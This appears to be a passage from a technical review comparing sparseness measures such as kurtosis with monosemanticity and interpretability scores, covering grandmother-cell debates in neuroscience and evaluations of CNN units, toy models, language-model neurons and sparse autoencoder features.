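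Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that this reasoning confuses two properties. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that a given thing activates. "Perplexity" is the degree to which the things that activate one neuron are unrelated, which is close to what researchers on artificial networks call polysemanticity. A sparse code can have high perplexity. For example, a rodent's hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in one part of an enclosure can fire in a completely different part of another, very similar enclosure.

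Plaut and McClelland also argued that nobody can prove a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on every possible thing. They used the estimate from Waydo and colleagues to argue against Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 objects per cell might all be the same person. If each cell responded to exactly one thing, even the low end of the estimate, 0.2%, would mean that a person knew only 500 things.

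Bowers's central claim, however, was about what a neuron codes for, which he distinguished from what it responds to. In a model of reading with one unit per word, for example, the word "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" but also partly activates the unit for "blue", because the words look alike. Each unit still codes for only one word, in the sense that removing it would remove the model's knowledge of that word alone. Plaut and McClelland accepted the distinction but pointed out that Bowers's evidence consisted of neurons' responses, which do not show where the brain stores its knowledge.

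They thought the hardest problem was deciding what counts as one thing. A person eats a particular piece of toast only once, so no neuron could have learned to recognise that piece. A neuron for toast in general would respond the same way to all toast, even when the difference between two kinds matters. Bowers replied in 2010 using another of their examples, a tulip on McClelland's dining table. He argued that the theory requires a neuron for that tulip only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip neuron is enough. This answers the worry that the brain would run out of neurons. It also means a researcher must find out which categories a person distinguishes before deciding whether a neuron codes for one of them.

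Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that the distinction between grandmother cells and distributed codes is hard to apply to real data. They argued that the two schemes lie on one continuum, which a sparseness measure may describe better. Such a measure avoids an arbitrary line between "one" and "several", but it leaves out perplexity. A neuron that responds to Aniston and Kudrow could have the same sparseness as one that responds to Aniston and the Eiffel Tower.

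In 2017, researchers reported that face-responsive neurons in monkeys encode dimensions along which faces vary, and took this as evidence against neurons for individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys had seen unfamiliar human faces, for which his theory predicts no dedicated neurons. His objection is fair whether or not he is right about grandmother cells, because an experiment that shows only unfamiliar faces cannot rule out a neuron for a familiar one.

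### Two populations of cells

Magyar and Collins dropped the assumption that all cells have the same response fraction. They used a later set of recordings, with 1,194 units from the hippocampus and an average of 97 pictures per session, and counted how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. If every unit had the same response fraction α, the chance of responding to k of S pictures would be

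P(k) = [S! / (k!(S − k)!)] αᵏ(1 − α)ˢ⁻ᵏ

The best single value of α was 0.26%, and it fitted very badly. Magyar and Collins then allowed two groups of cells, each with its own α. In the hippocampus, about 7% of cells responded to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% responded to only about 0.1%. (Their detailed results put the smaller group at 6%, the value behind the last column of the table.)

| Pictures that drove the unit | Units recorded | Expected with one group | Expected with two groups |
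|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A one-group model cannot account for both the large number of unresponsive units and the 32 units that responded to three or more pictures. The two-group model also fitted well in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the hippocampus's input, but less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex.

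The sparser group is easy to overlook because a cell that responds to 0.1% of stimuli has about a 91% chance of responding to none of 97 pictures. Magyar and Collins could detect the group only because they had so many units that a few in it happened to respond to one of the pictures. According to the fitted values, the more responsive group makes up only 6% of the cells but produces about 62% of all responses, so the cells that researchers notice are far from typical of the region.

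Many recorded units combine the spikes of more than one neuron, and when Magyar and Collins allowed for this, the response fraction of the larger group fell to about 0.06%. Including cells that never fired during the recordings could lower it further. The two groups may also be the same kind of cell, since Magyar and Collins suggest that a cell that seldom responds to famous people might respond much more often to musical tunes.

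### From response fraction to concepts per cell

Magyar and Collins then asked what such a low response fraction implies about meaning. Suppose a brain stores T concepts, each cell responds to c of them, and a typical picture activates m concepts at once. Each active concept has a c/T chance of being one of the cell's own. As long as c and m are both small compared with T,

response fraction ≈ mc / T

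If each cell responded to one concept and each picture activated one concept, the response fraction would be 1/T, where T is the number of concepts the brain stores. A fraction of 0.1% would then mean that the brain stores only 1,000 concepts. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, so 0.1%, though small, is much too high for the simplest version of the grandmother-cell theory.

Magyar and Collins assume, for illustration, a total of one million concepts, including memories of individual events. With the corrected response fraction of 0.06%, mc is then about 600. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch estimate that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts, which would reduce mc to about 6.

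The response fraction gives only the product of m and c. A product of 600 could mean that each picture activates one concept and each cell responds to 600, that each picture activates 600 and each cell responds to one, or anything in between. Magyar and Collins expect several concepts to be active at once, because a picture of Aniston may call up the series, particular episodes and other actors. The response fraction of a cell with one concept could therefore exceed 1/T, and it would not distinguish that cell from one with many concepts in a brain where each picture activates fewer concepts.

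Collins had earlier been more favourable to grandmother cells. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin (2006) argued that such cells could form an efficient code, provided that other cells represented the input in a distributed way. Magyar and Collins think the low response fractions strengthen the case for conceptual cells, but only together with the testing sessions, which provide the evidence that the responses are conceptual.

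### A cell that the Treves–Rolls index would miss

Rolls and Treves reported an average Treves–Rolls index (a) of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus that respond when the animal looks at a particular place. Magyar and Collins show that this figure need not conflict with the response fractions of 0.1% in humans, though it seems far denser, because the index can depend almost entirely on a cell's weak background responses.

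A hypothetical cell makes the argument concrete. It responds to 0.1% of stimuli at an average of 20 spikes per second, with a standard deviation of 5. To all other stimuli it fires at an average of 1 spike per second, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Its overall mean rate is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 1.019

The mean of a squared rate is the square of the mean plus the variance, which is 2.44 for the weak responses and 425 for the strong ones. Over all stimuli, the mean square is therefore

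0.999 × 2.44 + 0.001 × 425 ≈ 2.863

and a = 1.019² / 2.863 ≈ 0.36. The weak responses alone would give 1/2.44, or about 0.41, so the strong responses barely change the index. As they become rarer, a approaches 0.41 and carries no information about them.

A threshold would easily separate the strong responses from the weak ones. If the strong responses follow a Gaussian distribution and the weak ones a gamma distribution, a threshold of 12 spikes per second catches about 95% of the strong responses and fewer than one in 10,000 of the weak ones. The response fraction would be close to 0.001, but based on the sparseness measure *a*, the cell would seem to respond to about a third of all stimuli.

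Kurtosis does register the strong responses. They lie about 19 spikes per second above the mean, and the cell's variance is only 1.82. Averaged over the strong responses, the fourth power of the deviation from the mean is about 185,700. Their contribution to kurtosis is therefore

0.001 × 185,700 / 1.82² ≈ 56

If the weak responses follow the same gamma distribution, adding the strong responses raises the cell's excess kurtosis from about 8.6 to about 60. Kurtosis is the better of the two statistics for detecting rare, strong responses, but it cannot show whether the stimuli that cause them share a concept.

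Memory researchers have used kurtosis within this limit to study the human hippocampus. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* compares spike counts for new and repeated words. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few of the repeated words, skewness and kurtosis should be higher for the repeated words. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports higher skewness and kurtosis in the hippocampus for items that patients later remembered, if firing had increased when they first saw those items, but not for forgotten ones. Kurtosis shows only that the remembered group contains some unusually strong responses, and the link to memory comes from sorting the items by what the patients had seen and remembered.

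## Tests where the content of the inputs is known

Researchers can record an artificial network's units as it processes a million labelled photographs, then check a selectivity score against what the photographs contain. A human patient can look at perhaps a hundred pictures in a session, so nobody can be sure what else a recorded neuron would respond to.

### Butterfly units in AlexNet

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports such a check on the image classifier AlexNet. Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, was a co-author. The team started with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and kept the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They compared several selectivity measures on 5,210 units from the network's last three hidden layers.

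The strictest measure, localist selectivity, requires every image of one category to activate a unit more strongly than any image outside it. Precision looks only at the 60 images that activate a unit most and gives the largest share that belongs to one category. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, compares averages:

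CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for the category that activates it most on average, and μ_other is its mean activation for all other images.

Gale and colleagues also used measures from signal detection, including "maximum informedness". This is the share of a category's images whose activations exceed a threshold (the hit rate) minus the share of other images whose activations exceed it (the false-alarm rate), for the category and threshold that make the difference largest. They did not use kurtosis or the Treves–Rolls and Vinje–Gallant indices.

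No unit met the localist standard, but in layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9.

Of the 60 images that most activated one unit in the layer fc6, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so its precision was 0.98. Its CCMAS was 0.92. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of about 5%. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. The unit's informedness peaked at 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold where it peaked were not Monarchs. The best hit rate of any unit without false alarms was only 8%, for a unit in fc7. The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, also for Monarchs, and the reported share of false alarms among the images above that threshold was again over 99%. No unit had a false-alarm share below 96%.

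Much of this failure comes from the rarity of the category, as Monarchs make up 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to 9% of the other images, the images above the threshold would include 1,241 Monarchs and about 65,000 others, so 98% of them would be false alarms. This is the highest share possible with an informedness of 0.91, so the reported 99% seems slightly too high. The share of false alarms, like kurtosis, depends on how common the category is, while the hit rate does not.

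The fc6 unit was active on about one image in six. If its positive activations followed an exponential distribution, which is roughly how Gale and colleagues describe them, its excess kurtosis would be about 33. A perfect on/off detector of something present in 2.6% of images would have the same value, and a perfect Monarch detector would have about 576.

Gale and colleagues demonstrated a different weakness in CCMAS with made-up data for ten categories of 100 images each. A unit that responds to a single image has a positive mean for that image's category and a mean of zero for every other category, so its CCMAS is 1.0. A unit that responds equally to all 100 images of one category and to nothing else also scores 1.0. Kurtosis would do worse, because it would be far higher for the single-image unit (995) than for the perfect detector (5.1).

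A unit can have a high CCMAS for more than one category. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the category best represented among its most activating images was "orangutan", with a precision of only 0.14. Such close scores were common across fc7, where the average CCMAS was 0.85 for a unit's best category and 0.83 for its second best.

Sparse firing alone can produce a high CCMAS. Suppose a unit fires at random on 0.1% of the images, and each of the 1,000 categories has about 720 images. By luck, one category will probably contain four or five of the firings, which gives a CCMAS of about 0.7. If the unit fired at random on half of the images, its CCMAS would be only about 0.06. A correlation between kurtosis and CCMAS would therefore be poor evidence that kurtosis tracks content.

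The result also depends on which label-based measure is used, because the measures agreed only weakly with one another. Precision correlated with CCMAS at 0.38 and with maximum informedness at 0.15. People's judgements disagreed with these measures too. Gale and colleagues generated images designed to activate each unit strongly and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers. For those units, the object they named matched the unit's most activating photograph in only 34% of cases in one layer and 23% in the other.

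Units in other networks did no better. Another method had labelled some units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 as bus detectors because their activity overlapped with the location of buses in images. For each of these units, more than 40 of the 100 images that activated it most did not show a bus.

The localist standard is strict, but Bowers and colleagues had earlier found units that met it in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once. However, a unit can fail to detect an object category without being polysemantic. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. If that feature were a particular orange-and-black pattern, the unit could be a good detector of it, even though ImageNet has no label for it.

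### Toy models with known features

Experimenters who build the features themselves avoid the problem of missing labels. Jermyn and colleagues compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained small networks to recover the features. Each feature was present in one in 64 inputs, at a random strength between 0 and 1. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all the features.

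Networks with the same error differed greatly in how many monosemantic neurons they had. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features each had a single monosemantic neuron. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so their input had to exceed a threshold before they fired. Most polysemantic neurons had positive biases and responded to most of the features.

Jermyn and colleagues did not calculate kurtosis, but it should separate these two groups well. A neuron that responded to one feature in proportion to its strength would have an excess kurtosis of about 110, while a neuron that added up all 512 features equally would have a value of about 0.2. The second neuron mixes many features, so the central limit theorem applies, and all the features are equally common. Neither condition holds for a neuron in a language model that responds to a few rare, unrelated topics.

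### Different concepts at different activation levels

Neurons can also have low kurtosis because they mix concepts, even when their activations make those concepts easy to tell apart. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted texts by labels such as "sports" and "business" and examined each neuron's activations separately for each label. They studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using film reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and texts that express emotions.

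They first ranked neurons by how strongly each concept activated them. The top 30% for one concept overlapped heavily with the top 30% for another, by more than 60% in GPT-2 when the concepts were positive and negative film reviews. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron with large activations on all text would rank highly for every concept.

Activations within a single concept were close to Gaussian, and for the highest-ranked neurons, the distributions for different concepts often had different means and limited overlap. Average kurtosis across Llama's neurons was between 3.16 and 3.99 in the five collections (an excess kurtosis of 0.16 to 0.99). These values were computed within single concepts, so they don't show what kurtosis would be with all the inputs pooled, which is how researchers use it as a sign of monosemanticity.

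The pooled value depends on how common each concept is. Suppose a neuron responds to two concepts with Gaussian activations of equal width, and the means are δ standard deviations apart. If p is the share of inputs with the first concept and q = p(1 − p), then

excess kurtosis = δ⁴q(1 − 6q) / (1 + δ²q)²

With δ = 4 and equally common concepts, the excess kurtosis is −1.28. It rises to about 1.8 if one concept makes up only 1% of the inputs, even though the same neuron separates the two concepts equally well in both cases.

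Haider and colleagues tested whether the model uses the ranges by trying to remove one concept without damaging the others. For each neuron and concept, they defined the range as activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. They set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the range, and compared this with setting it to zero on every input.

On encyclopedia articles, completely silencing half of the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points for the target concept and by 15 for the others. Silencing them only when their activations fell within the target concept's range lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama, completely silencing 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the other concepts by 91 points, and the range method lowered it by 66. The activation level therefore carries information about the concept, but the ranges in Llama must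 overlap a good deal.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turned this idea into a score. Let f₁ to f_k be a unit's activation distributions for k concepts, and let H be entropy in bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the distributions differ:

JSD = H(average of f₁ … f_k) − average of H(f₁) … H(f_k)

The unit's concept separability score is √(JSD / log₂ k). It is 0 if the unit has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. A special rule also assigns a score of 1 when all of a unit's activations come from one concept.

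They applied the score to Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 and to sparse autoencoders for both. For Gemma, the average scores were as follows.

| Labels | Original neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

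SAE features were more separable in every collection. One method of removing a concept reduced each activation according to how likely it was to have come from that concept. This was more precise in the SAE than in the original model in 38 of 40 comparisons, whereas setting whole units to zero worked better in the SAE in only 19 of 40.

A unit can have high separability and still be polysemantic by the usual definition, because it can respond to several concepts at clearly separate activation levels. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. A unit that responded to four equally common topics at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have the maximum separability of 1 and an excess kurtosis of −1.36. If it instead fired at random on 1% of the texts in each topic, its separability would be 0 and its excess kurtosis 95.

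The special rule can greatly change the scores of sparse features. Suppose an on/off unit fires for every text in one of four topics and for nothing else. If its zeros count as part of the distributions, it scores only 0.64, less than the 0.71 for a unit that fires for two of the topics. The rule raises the one-topic unit's score to 1, but a single stray firing on another topic would return it to about 0.64. The rule would also give a score of 1 to a feature that fired on just one text, whatever it stood for. Some of the advantage of SAE features could therefore come from how rarely they fire.

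### How similar the activating images are

Tests that use labels can only cover concepts that somebody has labeled. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. They compare two images by the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate encoder assigns to them (1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles).

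For each feature, they rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, the Monosemanticity Score is

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

with both sums over all pairs of different images. The paper describes the score as a weighted average, as here, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The printed version would give tiny values for any sparse feature, whereas the reported scores go up to 1.00.

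The score can distinguish features with identical activation histograms. Suppose that, in a collection of 1,000 images, one feature fires at full strength on ten pictures of lighthouses, and another on five pictures of lighthouses and five of tractors. The encoder gives two pictures of the same kind of thing a similarity of 0.8, and a picture of a lighthouse and one of a tractor a similarity of 0.05.

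Ten images form 45 pairs. For the lighthouse feature, every pair has a similarity of 0.8, so its MS is 0.8. For the mixed feature, 20 pairs show the same kind of thing and 25 do not, so

MS = (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.05) / 45 ≈ 0.38

The table adds a third feature, which fires on 200 pictures of lighthouses in a collection that has that many.

| Feature fires on | Excess kurtosis | S | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
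| 10 lighthouses | 95 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 lighthouses and 5 tractors | 95 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 200 lighthouses | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Kurtosis gives different values to the two lighthouse features, even though they stand for the same concept, and the same value to the first two features, which do not stand for the same concept. MS can do better because it depends on which images produced the responses.

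Pach and colleagues checked MS against people's judgements. They showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one unit. Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the set whose unit had the higher MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by 0.5 or more.

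The score was applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The original neurons in CLIP all scored about 0.01. SAE features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE, and the best feature in each of the widest SAEs scored 1.00.

The original neurons were at a disadvantage, however, because their activations can be negative, so after rescaling an ordinary image has a weight well above zero. Suppose the 1% of images that share a concept have a weight of 1 and all the others have 0.5. The concept's images then supply about 2% of the total weight, and pairs of them supply only 0.04% of the weight in the average. The score would barely exceed the average similarity of random pairs, no matter how similar the top images were. MS therefore partly measures sparseness itself, at least when it is used to compare dense neurons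 with sparse features.

The result also depends on the encoder. The original neurons scored 0.01 with DINOv2 and about 0.48 with a version of CLIP. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* attributes such differences to how similar an encoder's representations of images are in general. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3, and the encoders' average MS values followed the same order. In the lighthouse example, an encoder with similarities of 0.9 within a kind and 0.5 between kinds would give the single-kind feature a score of 0.90 and the mixed feature 0.68, so the mixed feature would look much better.

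An encoder can also miss a concept whose examples don't look alike. The human neuron that responded to both photographs of Halle Berry and her written name might get a low MS, because an image encoder could give a face and a line of text very different embeddings.

### A score without labels or a separate encoder

The July 2026 paper on latent activation coherence proposes the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs neither labels nor a second model. It represents each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it. A feature is active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share, divided by the number active on at least one of them. For example, if two images each have ten active features and share four, their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. A feature's TMS is the average similarity between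 pairs of images that activate it.

A feature for bird wings should tend to be active along with features for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic feature should be active with a more varied set of features. The paper tests this on 54 SAEs trained on activations from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. The correlation between TMS and MS across the features of an SAE ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. It exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs for DINOv3, the encoder with the lowest general similarity between images. The scores disagreed, for example, on a DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its MS was about 0.3, higher than that of a less mixed feature, but its TMS was only 0.05.

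A second test removed the features that a simple classifier relied on most for a given image category and measured how far its accuracy for that category fell. When only the top feature was removed, SAEs with a higher average TMS tended to have a larger drop, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The correlations for MS were 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82. With 32 features removed, neither score was related to the drop for CLIP.

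TMS is also linked to sparseness, because any two images that activate a feature share at least that feature. If exactly ten features are active on each image, the lowest possible similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. If 64 are active, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. SAEs that allow fewer active features therefore have a higher minimum. The paper reports higher TMS for one type of SAE with ten active features than with 32 or 64, and the higher minimum may explain part of that difference.

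Context can also distort the score. A feature that responds to both parasols and seagulls might score well because both appear on beaches, while a feature for the colour red might score badly because red things appear in many settings.

### Polysemanticity among the most dominant features

Averages over all features can hide problems in the few that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, defines a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with thousands of features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input.

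The paper's test, DAME, is an automated interpretability score. A language model reads an explanation of a feature and ranks three new examples by how strongly they should activate it. The examples come from the feature's high, middle and low activations. The score is the share of rankings that are completely correct, and guessing would get one in six right. Ranking tests more than whether a feature fires. For 80 synthetic features, the researchers wrote false explanations that swapped the high and middle levels. DAME scored the true explanation above the false one for all 80, while tests of only whether a feature fired did so for at most 22.

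Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when the researchers compared features that fired about equally often. It was largest, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points, in two designs that fix the number of active features. Two other designs showed no significant gap.

A lower DAME score could mean that a feature is polysemantic or that its explanation is poor. The paper acknowledges that a good score doesn't prove monosemanticity, because an explanation can predict a feature's activity without showing how many concepts it stands for. The paper's stricter test used 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts. The firings of the most dominant features were less likely to stay within a single concept, after a correction for how common the concepts were. This supports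 the claim of hidden polysemanticity without relying on a language model's judgement.

### Comparisons with sparseness

None of these studies compares its main measure with the lifetime kurtosis, a or S of the same units. The closest comparison comes from Pach and colleagues, who trained SAEs with 12,288 features and varied the limit on how many could be active per image. The third column is an estimate for a test set of 50,000 images.

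| Limit on active features per image | Variance reconstructed | Images that activate an average feature | Average MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 4 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 61% | 40 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 67% | 81 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 204 | 0.07 |

Kurtosis would rise with MS across these SAEs. An on/off feature that fired at the average rate would have an excess kurtosis of about 240 with a limit of 50 and about 13,600 with a limit of 1. The small number of images does not explain the higher average MS, because random sets of images would score about 0.01 whatever their size. But a strict limit removes weak firings, which tend to be less specific than strong ones even for the same feature. The SAEs also learn different features under different limits. The comparison therefore shows that sparser dictionaries score higher on average, but it doesn't show that the sparser features within a dictionary are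 more monosemantic.

Tighter limits may also have a drawback that an average over features would not show. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, sparser SAEs generally concentrated more activation in their dominant features, which had lower DAME scores. This was true for 17 of 18 combinations of SAE design and size in GPT-2 Small.

The same paper describes how kurtosis can rise with no gain in monosemanticity. In one SAE, a feature fired on "the" 316 times and another fired on possessives such as "whose" 57 times. They fired together only seven times, but adding either feature's direction to the model had similar effects on its output. The paper calls this splitting of one direction between features that fire in different contexts "sharding". If an on/off feature that fired on 2% of tokens were split into two that each fired on 1%, each one's excess kurtosis would be 95, up from 45 for the original,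 although both would add the same thing to the model's activations.

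## Correlations between kurtosis and interpretability in language models

One study has directly measured the correlation for features in language models. In a short appendix, Cunningham and colleagues report that SAE features with higher kurtosis tend to have higher automated interpretability scores. They pooled features from every layer of the residual stream of Pythia, a family of language models, and from dictionaries half to eight times the layer's size.

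The appendix's text gives the correlation as 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.19 for skewness, but its table gives 0.15 for kurtosis and 0.20 for skewness. The better predictor is therefore kurtosis in the text but skewness in the table, and the appendix does not explain the difference. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in scores that a straight-line relationship accounts for. For kurtosis, that share is about 2% using the table's value and 6% using the text's.

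Suppose a researcher picks two features at random and guesses that the one with higher kurtosis also has the higher interpretability score. If both quantities followed Gaussian distributions, the guess would be right 55% of the time with a correlation of 0.15 and 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.24, compared with 50% by chance.

The true relationship could be stronger than these correlations indicate. Kurtosis varies over several orders of magnitude, so a few features with very large values can dominate an ordinary correlation. If the logarithm of kurtosis were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 and had a correlation of 0.4 with the score, kurtosis itself would have a correlation of about 0.21. Noise in the scores also weakens the correlation. If noise made up half of the scores' variance, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to 0.34 with a noise-free score.

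Pooling the layers could have the opposite effect. In the same study, the advantage of SAE features over other directions shrank from early layers to late ones. If features in early layers also have heavier tails, part of the correlation reflects differences between layers rather than between features within a layer. Features that need little context could produce this pattern, since Liu and Han find them both more non-Gaussian and easier to explain.

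Cunningham and colleagues had another mathematical reason, besides the central limit theorem, to expect kurtosis to correlate with interpretability. Earlier work had shown that finding a sparse dictionary can be restated as finding directions that maximise the sum of the fourth powers of the projections. They also thought the correlation explained why ICA did best among the alternatives they tested. But ICA explicitly looks for non-Gaussian directions, and it still scored below the SAEs in the early layers and only matched them in layer 4.

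### How the score works

Cunningham and colleagues adapted their scoring method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They recorded each feature's activations on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens. GPT-4 read five of the 20 passages with the highest activations and wrote a description of what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other passages, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations on those 640 tokens.

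The procedure skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages. The correlation therefore excludes the rarest features, which would have the most extreme kurtosis values. An on/off feature that fired on one token in each of 20 passages would already have an excess kurtosis of about 160,000.

The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations, so a description that lists several unrelated things can still score well. Among the first five features in one dictionary, GPT-4 described the feature with the highest score, 0.57, as responding to the number 5 and, at moderate to low activations, to personal names and some nouns. Another of the five, described as "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19.

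*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives further examples of misleading scores. It generated new text to match each feature's description and checked whether the feature fired. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, although flaws in the generated text may explain three of them. Features with high sensitivity but scores of 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable on inspection.

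### The emphasis on top passages

Top-and-random scoring mixes high-activation passages with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report two reasons why Bills and colleagues used it. First, neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Second, polysemantic neurons may have no simple explanation, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well the method would work if polysemanticity were already solved. Because the score sets polysemanticity aside, it is a poor test of whether a feature is monosemantic.

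The sampling also raises the scores of units whose variance comes from a few large activations. Suppose a description correctly picks out the token with the highest activation in each of the five top passages and predicts nothing else. If the unit does not activate on the other 635 tokens, the score is 1. If the unit's activations are Gaussian, the five peaks lie about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, activations on the other tokens vary as usual, and the score is about 0.38. The sampling inflates even this lower score, because predicting only the Gaussian unit's 20 highest activations over all 3.2 million tokens would give a correlation of about 0.01.

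Kurtosis and the score can also both miss a weak second concept. In an earlier example, adding an equally common, unrelated concept at 30% of full strength lowered a unit's excess kurtosis only from 95 to 80. A description that names only the main concept would still have a correlation of 0.96 with that unit's activations on representative text. If the second concept drove the unit at full strength, excess kurtosis would fall to 45 and the correlation to 0.70. The two measures would therefore rise and fall together across such units, even though a weak second concept barely lowers either one.

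Cunningham and colleagues repeated their comparison of methods using only random passages. The scores were much lower, but SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. The researchers point out that small random samples should underestimate the score of a heavy-tailed feature, because they rarely contain its strong activations. The random-only result supports the claim that SAE features are easier to explain than other directions, but it doesn't test the link with kurtosis, because the appendix reports that correlation only for top-and-random scores.

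Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested top-and-random scoring and 17 other ways of judging a description. They took a concept that correctly described a unit and made it too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad, by adding false ones. The score from a sound measure should fall in both cases. Correlation passed this test when calculated on all the data but failed with top-and-random sampling.

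They illustrate the difficulty with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the pictures that activate the neuron, the labels "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Raters must also see the pictures that don't activate it to tell that "animal" is too broad. A label this broad could also cover two unrelated concepts.

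### Frequency and scores in recent autoencoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the kurtosis correlation for current SAEs. The closest study is *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares other statistics with automated scores for the first 3,072 features of two kinds of SAE. Features that fired less often scored higher, as did features with a higher mean activation. Since an on/off feature's kurtosis depends only on how often it fires, kurtosis would probably have correlated with the scores too.

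The strongest predictor was token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's firings are spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of its firings that fall on token i, then

token entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Unlike kurtosis, token entropy depends on which inputs make a feature fire. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally often on 1,000 different tokens has an entropy of 6.9. Token entropy is still an imperfect guide to whether a feature stands for one concept, because a feature that detects medical writing fires on many different words and so has high entropy.

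The Kronecker paper used a different score, detection, which is one of several proposed in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In the detection test, a language model reads a feature's description and decides which passages activate the feature. The Kronecker paper used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, and drew the activating ones from the upper half of the feature's activations. It then averaged the share of activating passages and the share of non-activating passages that the model classified correctly.

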